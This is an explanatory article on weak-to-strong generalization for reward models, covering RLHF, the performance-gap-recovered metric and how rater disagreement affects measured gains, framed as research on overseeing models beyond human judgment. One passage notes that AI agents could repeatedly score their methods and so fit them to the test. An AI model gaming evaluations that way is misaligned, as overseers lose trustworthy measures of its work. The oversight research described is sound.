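# Why preference judgments resist correction by a stronger learner

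## Weak teachers, stronger students and preference labels

A strong machine learning model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and measured it on language tests, chess puzzles and human preferences between chatbot answers. The gain was much smaller on preferences than on language tests, and they left the reason as an open question. One possible reason is that people who disagree about chatbot answers often have different values and tastes, so there is no mistake for a stronger model to correct. Evaluating this explanation requires knowing how developers collect preferences, what they train on them, and what the experiment compares.

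### How preference pairs shape a chatbot

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of writing. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way but little ability to use it in conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained Llama model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces the right name, then runs on into loosely related dates and scraps of web text. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

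Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one form of that further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, which means they continued its training on a small, chosen dataset. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from the models for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater (the person doing the labeling) has marked as better.

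The pairs train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

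The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Each answer has a single score for all raters, so disagreement among raters can appear only as a smaller gap between two scores.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

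loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer).

When the reward model scores the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. When the two answers are level it is 0.69, and when the chosen answer is one point behind it is 1.31. Training therefore changes the scores a lot for pairs that the model ranks the opposite way from the rater, and little for pairs where it already agrees with the rater by a wide margin. The loss does not depend on how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer. Some developers ask raters for strength of preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they still tend to reduce the rating to a plain choice before training.

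In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it began. The method has large effects. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The chatbot also picks up whatever the reward model learned from its preference pairs, including mistakes and one-sided tastes.

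RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and other work with checkable answers, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its answer passes a check. According to Lambert, preference training mostly covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

### Supervision by a weaker model

RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when raters no longer can. In their example, an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and no person can reliably judge whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses almost the same example, and adds that overseeing models smarter than people has been a largely theoretical problem so far but may not be for much longer.

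A direct experiment on this problem runs into an obvious obstacle. If people cannot judge the answers, they also cannot check whether their supervision worked. Burns and colleagues therefore moved the whole problem down a level, with a weak model in the place of the human supervisor and a strong model in the place of the system beyond human judgment. The researchers keep the correct labels and can score everyone. The procedure has four steps:

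1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels, the labels that the experiment treats as correct. This model is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label a fresh set of examples, which played no part in its own training.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels alone. This model is the student.
4. Fine-tune the same large model, from the same starting point, on gold labels. This is the ceiling model, and it gives an estimate of what the large model can do under good supervision.

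All three models then take the same test, again with gold labels as the key.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write the procedure out for reward models. They divide the training pairs of a preference dataset into two halves. The human choices in one half train the teacher, in one of their setups a Llama model with about one billion parameters. The teacher then relabels the other half for a student with eight billion. Its labels are soft labels: instead of naming a winner, the teacher gives the probability, from the Bradley-Terry formula, that one answer is better than the other. Suppose that the teacher puts this probability at 0.6 for some pair, and the student puts it at p. The student's loss on the pair is

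loss = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p),

which reaches its lowest value at p = 0.6. The student's target on every pair is thus the teacher's opinion, right or wrong.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues introduced a measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy).

For preference data, accuracy is the share of test pairs on which a model gives the higher score to the answer that the gold label marks as better. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 70%, the large model reaches 78% when trained on the teacher's labels (the student), and it reaches 90% when trained on gold labels (the ceiling). The student gains 8 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 8/20, or 0.4. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched the teacher, 1 if it matched the ceiling,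 and negative if it did worse than the teacher.

Researchers still use the setup and the measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods on a chat preference dataset. The agents raised the PGR from 0.23, reached by hand tuning, to 0.97, but one of their methods brought no clear gain when applied at production scale.

### Why a student can surpass its teacher

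It is not obvious that a student trained to imitate its teacher should ever outperform it. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student ought to reproduce the teacher exactly, errors included, for a PGR of zero. Real experiments use limited data and few passes over it, so the student may not copy the teacher exactly.

Their explanation is that the student does not have to learn the task from the teacher. A model that can write complicated code should already have an internal representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. The labels only have to indicate which of its many representations to use. Similarly, a fluent French speaker might be given sentences that a beginner has sorted into grammatical and ungrammatical, with a fair number of mistakes. The speaker would soon see what the sorting is about and could then do it better than the beginner.

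If this is right, a large model with little pretraining should fail to surpass its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of snapshots of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, saved at successive points of pretraining. Students from early snapshots failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability to do so emerged with further pretraining, in what the researchers describe as a phase transition. This is good evidence that a language model's ability to surpass a weak teacher depends largely on prior knowledge.

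Yao and colleagues also model this mathematically, representing the truth as a direction in d-dimensional space and the teacher as another direction that partly aligns with it. A student that starts in a random direction has an overlap with the truth on the order of only 1/√d, and when d is very large it learns almost nothing even from gold labels. Pretraining starts the student much closer to the truth. Although the teacher's labels are biased, they then pull the student closer still, until the bias outweighs that pull and progress stops.

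*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a second proof, which concerns reward models in particular. The strong model is a simple two-layer network that initially encodes the small region of its input space containing the relevant feature, but not the feature itself. Training on the weak model's outputs is enough for the network to learn the feature, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of that region rather than the size of the whole space. The proof shows that this kind of elicitation can work, but not how often it does, because the network is far simpler than a language model and the experiments use synthetic data.

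Both proofs assume there is a truth for the student to learn. Yao and colleagues define a ground-truth function, and the student succeeds by ending up closer to it than the teacher is. Awano and Suzuki assume that every pair of prompt and answer has a true reward, and they treat an observed reward as the true one plus random error. Neither proof allows for two raters who want different things.

### Whether a preference has a right answer

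Correcting a label means replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and on many tasks a right one clearly exists. Lambert contrasts asking who is president with choosing between two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in tidy couplets and the other playing on the fish's three-second memory. A reader may strongly prefer one poem, but there is no fact to look up. Much preference data lies between these cases, as when one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. Lambert also observes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct in any global sense, since both may be right or both wrong.

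The gold label for such a pair is usually one rater's choice or a majority vote. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each to save money. Their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on data like these therefore measures agreement with whoever labeled the pair. When a student disagrees with its teacher, its answer counts as a correction if it matches the rater's choice and as an error if it doesn't, even if the next rater would have sided with the student.

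Preference labels also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer that helps a user with something dangerous could win under the first instructions and lose under the second, even if no rater made a mistake.

So the small gain on preference data has two possible explanations, depending on what the disagreement among raters consists of.

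On one reading, variation in preference labels is noise that would vanish if raters were careful, informed and consistent. The Bradley-Terry model in Lambert's account fits this reading, since it treats observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of a strength that each answer has. If that is right, a strong enough student might recover the right label from flawed ones.

Perspective variation is stable disagreement between raters that comes from their values, tastes, backgrounds or readings of the task. Ouyang and colleagues write that some of their labeling rests on value judgments, which a contractor's beliefs, culture and personal history may influence. Where raters disagree for such reasons, there may be no single right label for a student to recover.

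## How much stronger students gain on preference data

All the models in the December 2023 study by Burns and colleagues came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers could therefore pair teachers and students of many sizes and see whether the gain depended on the difference in size.

The preference data came from several datasets that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The teachers trained on half of the pairs, and the students made a single pass over the other half.

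On preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap between teacher and ceiling. This share, the performance gap recovered (PGR), almost never exceeded 20%, even when teacher and student were close in size. On 22 language tests, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. Chess fell in between, with a PGR near zero for the weakest teachers and above 40% for some pairs of similar size.

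The gain on preferences was tiny in percentage points. Accuracies ranged from about 60% to 72%. For example, if a teacher scored 62% and its ceiling was 72%, a student with a PGR of 10% would score 63%. Students still outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing, so the effect was present but much weaker.

A little of the contrast may come from the training procedure. On the language tests, Burns and colleagues made two passes over the data and kept the version of the student that best matched held-out teacher labels, a method known as early stopping. They did not use early stopping on the preference data. Judging by their figures, it added roughly 5 points of PGR on the language tests, far too little to explain the difference.

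### What helped and what did not

One attempted remedy, bootstrapping, uses the smallest model's labels to train a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for the next size up, and so on to the largest. This worked well on chess but brought no improvement on preferences. Burns and colleagues suspect that small steps helped on chess because PGR fell there as the gap between teacher and student widened. On preferences, PGR was roughly constant across gap sizes, which would leave little to gain from smaller steps.

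A second round of language training helped more. Before giving the student any of the teacher's labels, the researchers trained it to predict the next word in the ChatGPT conversations. They removed the ratings and kept both good and bad replies, so the student didn't learn which replies people had preferred. This training raised the accuracy of both the student and the ceiling model, so the researchers measured the student against the improved ceiling. The PGR was still about 10 to 20 points higher than before, and it also rose when the teachers had the extra training.

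The researchers also looked for the best point to stop training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on gold labels often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data as it began to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Stopping each run at its best accuracy on gold labels added about 5 points of PGR. This result helps explain the problem more than it solves it, because anyone who had the gold labels would not need a weak teacher.

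Language training and ideal stopping together gave results that Burns and colleagues call "competitive with the NLP [natural language processing] and chess settings". They also list "poor performance on the RM [reward model] setting even with our best methods" among the limitations of their work. The two statements are compatible because the better result depends on gold labels, which a real supervisor would not have. A separate remedy worked on the language tests, where adding a loss term that rewarded students for confident predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap.

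Even so, differences in values alone do not easily explain the effect of the language training. If students gained little because the labels reflected irreconcilable tastes, more reading without any ratings should not have helped much, since it contained no information about the raters.

### A task that base models may not represent well

Burns and colleagues suggest a different reason. A base model, which has had only pretraining, may not naturally represent which reply a labeler would prefer. If the teacher's labels only point the student to something it has already learned, they should work best when the relevant concept is salient, or prominent among the student's internal representations. A base model was trained on many reviews, so it probably already represents whether a review is positive. Pretraining gives it much less reason to represent which of two chatbot replies is better.

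One way to measure salience is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity without changing the model. On a selection of language tests, probes trained on gold labels reached an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on the same labels. After the models were fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, new probes trained on gold labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the right answer easier for a linear probe to detect.

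This measurement is reported only for language tests. For preferences, the evidence for the salience explanation is indirect, mainly that the student improved after training on unrated conversations. The student may have lacked a good representation of chatbot replies before that training, or it may have improved simply because it became familiar with the format.

Pretraining may have inflated the gains on the language tests in another way. Burns and colleagues note that questions much like the test questions probably appear in online forums, so the students had in effect trained on some of the material. Such exposure is not necessary for a large gain, though. In a separate experiment, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models that had been pretrained without labels. The students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap.

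The salience explanation does not depend on people's values, because a preference task could be hard for a base model to represent even if all raters agreed. But the two explanations may overlap. If raters weigh accuracy, tone and length differently, "the better reply" is a mixture of several concepts, and a model might represent each of them clearly without representing the mixture as a single concept. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities. Burns and colleagues say it is still unknown what explains the difference between "relatively strong results on NLP datasets" and "relatively poor results with reward models".

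### Results on six public datasets

The most detailed follow-up came in May 2026, when Le and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on six public preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Alongside their Llama models of one and eight billion parameters, they used a Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion and a Qwen student with eight billion. Unlike the students in the original study, both students had already been trained as chat assistants. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the accuracies.

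The following results are from plain training on the teacher's labels. Each group of three accuracies gives the teacher, the student and the ceiling.

| Dataset | Source or type of labels | Llama accuracies (%) | Llama PGR | Qwen accuracies (%) | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Several human raters, graded | 74.0 / 75.7 / 79.3 | 32% | 75.7 / 72.7 / 79.2 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Human choices | 69.5 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 99% | 71.1 / 71.5 / 71.3 | 173% |
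| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings | 74.9 / 76.7 / 77.3 | 73% | 77.0 / 76.6 / 77.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Human choices | 70.0 / 73.1 / 72.5 | 123% | 71.8 / 73.3 / 72.7 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choice of the safer answer | 85.9 / 90.8 / 89.3 | 146% | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.1 | 1,025% |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 89.2 / 90.2 / 91.1 | 56% | 89.3 / 88.8 / 92.0 | −19% |

The Llama students did far better than the 10% in the original study. Every one of them beat its teacher, and two outperformed the model trained on gold labels. The Qwen figures vary widely, mainly because several of the gaps between teacher and ceiling were tiny, and dividing by a tiny gap inflates any difference. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling led the teacher by only 0.08 points, or one pair in a test set of 1,222. But the negative result on HelpSteer3 is a real decline, because the gap was 3.5 points and the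 student fell 3.1 points below its teacher.

Another problem with the PKU-SafeRLHF figures is that the ceiling was too low. The Llama model trained on that dataset's gold labels scored 89.3% on that dataset's test set, while the same model trained on RAIL's gold labels scored 96.5% on the same test. Using the higher score as the ceiling lowers the Llama student's PGR from 146% to 46%. The same correction lowers the Qwen student's PGR from 1,025% to 11%.

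Leaving this dataset out and adding up the points over the other five gives a fairer summary. The Llama students gained 10.7 of the 15.2 points available, or 70%. The Qwen students lost 2.1 points in total when they could have gained 7.8. Both families learned from the same datasets and took the same tests, so the raters' disagreements were the same for both. The difference must come largely from the models and how they trained, and partly from chance, since sampling error alone can move a single accuracy by a point or more on tests of this size.

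UltraFeedback's preference labels derive from GPT-4's ratings of the answers on several dimensions. Students did not gain clearly more on it than on the two helpfulness datasets with human labels. The Llama student's 73% lies between its results on those two datasets, and the Qwen student fell slightly below its teacher. This suggests that differences between human raters are not the main obstacle.

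This is weak evidence against the value-based explanation. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size, any of which could hide an effect of the labeler. HelpSteer3 combines judgments from several people, which may remove some disagreement before training begins. Ratings from a single model can also be inconsistent, since GPT-4 may judge similar answers differently. The harmlessness datasets don't resolve the question, because Le and colleagues don't say who labeled two of them. A proper test would have people and a model label the same pairs, then train students on each set of labels.

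Human choices in Anthropic's two datasets are hard to predict. Even the Llama models trained on gold labels reached only about 73% accuracy, close to the top of the range in OpenAI's data, yet the Llama students matched or slightly exceeded that. So a low ceiling on human preference data does not in itself prevent a student from recovering most of the gap.

### Confidence and representation anchoring

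Le and colleagues also tried the confidence term that had worked so well on language tests, but its benefit did not carry over reliably. For Llama, it did worse than plain training on four of the six datasets, and on two of those four the student scored below its teacher. For Qwen, it did better than plain training on four of the six, though usually by less than a point.

The size of the models may be part of the reason. Burns and colleagues saw the large improvement when the student was vastly bigger than its teacher, but smaller students did slightly worse than with plain training. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested a similar method on language tasks with models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. It found higher scores on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance. A small gain from the confidence term at this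 scale is therefore weak evidence about preferences.

The method that Le and colleagues propose, representation anchoring, helped much more. It starts from the worry that training on a narrow set of weak labels can damage useful knowledge in the student. To prevent this, they keep an unchanged copy of the student and penalize the student for drifting away from it:

loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ × distance from the copy.

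The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations as they process each answer. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose 0.0001 on HelpSteer3 and kept it for all the other datasets. After training they discard the copy, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

Across the twelve combinations of dataset and model family, plain students finished on average 1.01 points below the ceiling, while anchored students finished 0.11 points above it. No anchored student ended below its teacher on the dataset it had trained on, and the Qwen student on HelpSteer3 moved from 3.1 points below its teacher to 0.3 above.

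This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the ceiling models learned from gold labels without the anchoring penalty, which might have improved them too. When Burns and colleagues tested extra language training, they dealt with this problem by giving the ceiling the same extra training as the student. Despite this bias, the anchored student's result shows that a student can match the accuracy of ordinary training on gold labels while learning only from a weak teacher.

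Anchoring also gives some evidence that representations matter. Le and colleagues froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted linear probes to them with gold labels. The probes reached 75.2% for the anchored student and 71.1% for the plain one, so anchoring had preserved information about preferences that plain training had made harder to extract. With a chat-trained student, the main difficulty may therefore be to avoid damaging the good representation of preferences it already has.

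### Transfer to other preference datasets

Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a student's gains carry over to preferences from another source, so they tested each model on the other two datasets in its category without further training. A student that had learned what makes an answer helpful, rather than the habits of a single dataset, should do well on all three helpfulness datasets.

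The plain students scored higher than their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfer tests, tied in one and lost by only 0.04 points in the other. Their average lead was about 2.4 points, twice their lead on the datasets they had trained on. The teachers seem to have learned dataset-specific patterns that hurt their scores on other datasets, and the students copied these only in part.

The same students look much weaker when compared with a strong model trained directly on the new dataset's gold labels, which they trail by an average of 6.37 points. Le and colleagues split this deficit into two parts. A strong model trained on gold labels from a different dataset fell 5.22 points short. Replacing those gold labels with a weak teacher's labels added only 1.15 points to the deficit, or only 0.23 with anchoring.

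Most of the deficit thus has nothing to do with weak supervision. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. The same model scored 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on that dataset's own labels. Training on good labels for one set of preferences prepares a model poorly for another, even when both datasets are meant to capture helpfulness.

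The raters behind these datasets may have wanted different things, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. A typical prompt in HelpSteer3 is more than three times as long as one in Anthropic Helpful, and a typical preferred answer is about seven times as long. Raters preferred the longer answer in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets. A reward model that has learned to associate length with quality would do worse wherever that association is weaker. Le and colleagues state that their experiments cannot separate such causes from differences in how people labeled the data.

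There is evidence that coverage matters too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, with fresh labels from a single reward model, so differences between human raters on the test pairs could not affect the results. Performance still depended on the training data, particularly on how closely the training comparisons connected to those in the test, and on how clearly the model separated good answers from bad ones. A reward model can therefore transfer poorly just because its training pairs didn't cover the comparisons it later has to make.

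Anchoring reduces these problems but does not remove them. When the Llama student moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised its lead over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points. On the same transfer, the anchored Qwen student ended up 2.6 points below its teacher, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

### Base models and tasks with checkable answers

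Le and colleagues used Llama and Qwen students that had already been trained as chat assistants, so their results don't show whether base models still struggle. Wen and colleagues came closer to the original conditions, using a base model with four billion parameters as the student and a chat model with half a billion as the teacher. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor HelpSteer2, and the tests also included pairs from two unrelated benchmarks.

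Hand tuning achieved a PGR of 0.23 on this data, which is better than the original study's 0.1 but still low. Most of the same methods also reached only about 0.2 on two other tasks, judging whether a math solution or a program is correct.

This matters because a math solution or a program is either correct or not, whatever the checker's values, so a low PGR can evidently arise without any difference of taste. The comparison is limited, however, because the researchers deliberately made all three tasks difficult and removed shortcuts from the data. It shows that preferences are not the only hard case, but not that they are hard for the same reason as math and code.

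The methods that AI agents later found in this study support the same conclusion. According to Anthropic, one method scored 0.97 on preferences, 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, so preferences were if anything the easiest of the three. This ranking should be treated with some caution because the agents developed the method on the preference data and could have their answers scored as often as they liked, which made it possible to fit the method to the test.

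One method combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own judgments of which answer is better, and weights each by its estimated reliability. It brought no clear gain at production scale. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with helpfulness preference data, the base model's own judgments were too weak to correct the teacher's labels.

This recalls the salience explanation, because a model with a clear representation of the better answer should be able to give a firmer judgment. The researchers, however, blame how they asked the model, which had to choose between A and B in a single step without reasoning first. They think a richer method might draw out more of the model's knowledge.

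In its open experiments, EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 of the language datasets where the models left room for improvement, but it did not report separate results for reward models. The size of the gain varied widely across datasets. The language figure in the original study is a median over many tasks, whereas the preference figure comes from one company's mixture of data, so part of the contrast could reflect the particular preference data used.

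*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) also trained reward models on weak labels, using 4,000 examples about harmlessness and teachers from the small GPT-2 family. It mainly studied how a student behaves when a second goal, such as helpfulness, conflicts with the one its teacher's labels are meant to convey. Accuracy on preference pairs also doesn't determine how good the resulting chatbot will be. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), training on a tiny model's feedback could produce better chatbots than training on human feedback.

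The small gain is therefore real, but it does not appear with every student. Base models have shown it in two studies with very different data, and in one of these the gain was just as small on math and code. Chat-trained Llama students recovered most of the gap on several human preference datasets, while Qwen students trained on the same data often recovered nothing. Any explanation based on the raters' values has to allow for this difference, because the raters want the same things whichever student is trained.

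## What disagreement does to the measured gain

When raters disagree, every model scores lower on a preference test. The performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't necessarily fall too, because it compares differences in accuracy. The algebra below shows which kinds of disagreement can lower PGR, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

### Random flips

Suppose that every test pair has a true label and that raters record the wrong one at random with probability e, the flip rate. A model with a true accuracy of a can then score a point in two ways. It can give the right answer on a pair with an intact label, with probability a(1 − e), or the wrong answer on a pair with a flipped label, with probability (1 − a)e. Together these give

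observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

When one model's accuracy is subtracted from another's, the first e cancels, so every gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. PGR divides one gap by another, so this factor cancels too:

observed PGR = (1 − 2e)(student − teacher) / [(1 − 2e)(ceiling − teacher)] = true PGR.

For example, suppose the true accuracies are 70% for the teacher, 85% for the student and 90% for the ceiling model. The student recovers 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling model, a PGR of 75%. If raters flip a quarter of the test labels, the accuracies become 60%, 67.5% and 70%. The student's lead over the teacher halves to 7.5 points, but the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model also halves, to 10 points, so PGR is still 75%.

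*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines PGR in terms of excess risk, the error a model makes beyond the unavoidable minimum. All three models share that minimum, so it cancels out of the differences here too.

The result depends on flips being spread evenly across pairs. Suppose half of the pairs are clear, with true accuracies of 80% for the weak supervisor, 84% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, and half are close calls, with accuracies of 60%, 78% and 80%. The overall PGR is 73%, and most of the student's gain comes from the close calls. If raters flip 40% of the labels on close calls and none on clear pairs, the measured gaps on close calls shrink to a fifth and PGR falls to 54%. If the student had gained mostly on clear pairs, PGR would have risen. Uneven flips only change the weight of each group, so they cannot push the overall PGR below the lowest group's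 PGR, which is 40% in this example.

Flips in the training labels are harder to analyze. Random flips do not change which answer wins more often, so with enough data a model can still learn the right order. With limited data, the flips make both the teacher and the ceiling model worse. The student can match a worse ceiling model more easily, but it also learns from worse labels, so PGR could rise or fall.

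### A stable majority

Now suppose the raters make no mistakes and differ only in taste. On some pair, 70% prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. If the gold label is the choice of one rater drawn at random, a model that picks A will match the label 70% of the time, and no model can do better. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, states the general rule that the lowest possible error on an item is 1 minus the share of raters who choose the most popular label.

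If we treat the majority's choice as the "true" label, this contested pair behaves exactly like a pair with a flip rate of 0.3. A student that can tell which side the majority takes will reach the 70% limit, whatever the minority's reasons. If raters split evenly, every model scores 50% on average and the pair adds nothing to any gap between models. Differences in values are therefore not enough to lower PGR.

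Accuracy alone also cannot show whether choices vary between people or within the same person. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each rater's choice is fixed and only the selection of the rater is random. They note that randomness in each comparison would give the same formula. People do sometimes change their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 cases.

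The limit is higher when the gold label is a majority vote. If 70% of the population prefers A, a majority of three random raters will favor A 78% of the time, and a majority of five will favor it 84% of the time. A model can then match the gold label more often than two raters match each other. This happened in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56% of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority 72% of the time.

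### Preferences that depend on the rater pool

Disagreement lowers PGR when the majority preference depends on who the raters are or what instructions they have, and the student cannot infer that preference from prior knowledge. The ceiling model learns the raters' conventions from many gold labels, but the student is trained only on the teacher's labels, which may reflect those conventions poorly.

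Suppose that 60 of every 100 pairs are settled, meaning any pool would choose the same answer, and that the answer to the other 40 depends on the pool.

| Pairs | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 settled | 70 | 85 | 90 | 75% |
| 40 pool-dependent | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0% |
| All 100 | 66 | 75 | 86 | 45% |

The student is as good as before on settled pairs, but its overall PGR falls from 75% to 45%. PGR is in effect an average over the two groups, weighted by how much each contributes to the gap between teacher and ceiling. Here the pool-dependent pairs contribute 8 of the gap's 20 points, and they would have to contribute about 87% of the gap to bring PGR down to the 10% that Burns and colleagues found.

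To do much damage to PGR, a convention must also be one that a large model can learn from gold labels but a small model cannot. If raters in a pool preferred longer answers, the teacher would learn this from its own gold labels and pass it on to the student. The teacher would then score about as well as the ceiling on those pairs, so those pairs would add little to the gap.

Some conventions clearly come from instructions. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, the researchers and their 70 crowdworkers at first disagreed over how far an answer's correctness should count toward its harmlessness and how an assistant should treat topics such as gun control. A student could not tell from general knowledge which policy the team had settled on. After the researchers changed the labeling scheme, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%, and over two months it climbed from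 between 60% and 70% to around 90%. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. But clearer instructions can reduce confusion as well as impose a policy, and agreement rates do not show how much each contributed.

Comparing expert and crowd raters gives a more direct estimate. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the figure was 8.5% of 246 cases. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound because unanimous pairs tend to be easier to judge.

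Chance could account for much of the 9% reversal rate, however. If all four raters belonged to one pool and each flipped 17% of labels at random, two pairs that were each unanimous would still pick opposite winners about 8% of the time. The comparison is rough because MultiPref's raters could also declare a tie, but it makes the 9% rate weak evidence of a real difference between the pools.

Ouyang and colleagues tested pool dependence by splitting their raters into five groups and training each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, so training on particular raters added about 3 points. If the student could not recover 3 of the 10 points in a typical gap but recovered 75% of the rest, PGR would be about 53%, which is a substantial drop but still far above 10%. Since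 all five groups worked for the same company under the same instructions, the test does not capture conventions that come from the instructions.

### The cost of a small gap

Although random flips leave PGR unchanged on average, they make it harder to measure. An accuracy p measured on n test pairs has a standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

When measured accuracy is 70% on 1,000 pairs, its standard error is 1.4 points. Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides such errors by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, so a smaller gap produces a larger error in PGR.

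In the example with true accuracies of 70%, 85% and 90%, suppose the three models make mistakes independently. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of PGR is then about 7 points. If raters flip a quarter of the labels, it rises to 14. Each flipped label reverses the scores of all three models on that pair, so the flips halve the measured accuracy gap but leave its sampling error as large as before. A measured PGR of 75% would then be compatible with true values from about 48% to 100%. Restoring the original precision would take four times as many test pairs. In general, a flip rate of e requires 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many.

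Dividing by the gap to calculate PGR magnifies the uncertainty in a student's accuracy. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student with an accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points and a PGR of 42.1% ± 4.2 points. The uncertainty grew because the gap was only about 21 points. With a gap of one point, the same uncertainty in accuracy would have become 90 points of uncertainty in PGR. Le and colleagues obtained a PGR above 1,000% by dividing by less than a tenth of a point.

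Their more ordinary figures are also sensitive to sampling error. On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama student recovered 99% of a 3.2-point gap. The test set had 2,332 pairs, so the student's accuracy had a standard error of about 0.9 points, or 29 points of PGR.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid if the teacher outscores the ceiling. This happened on two of four language tests when a Mistral model supervised a Llama model of similar size.

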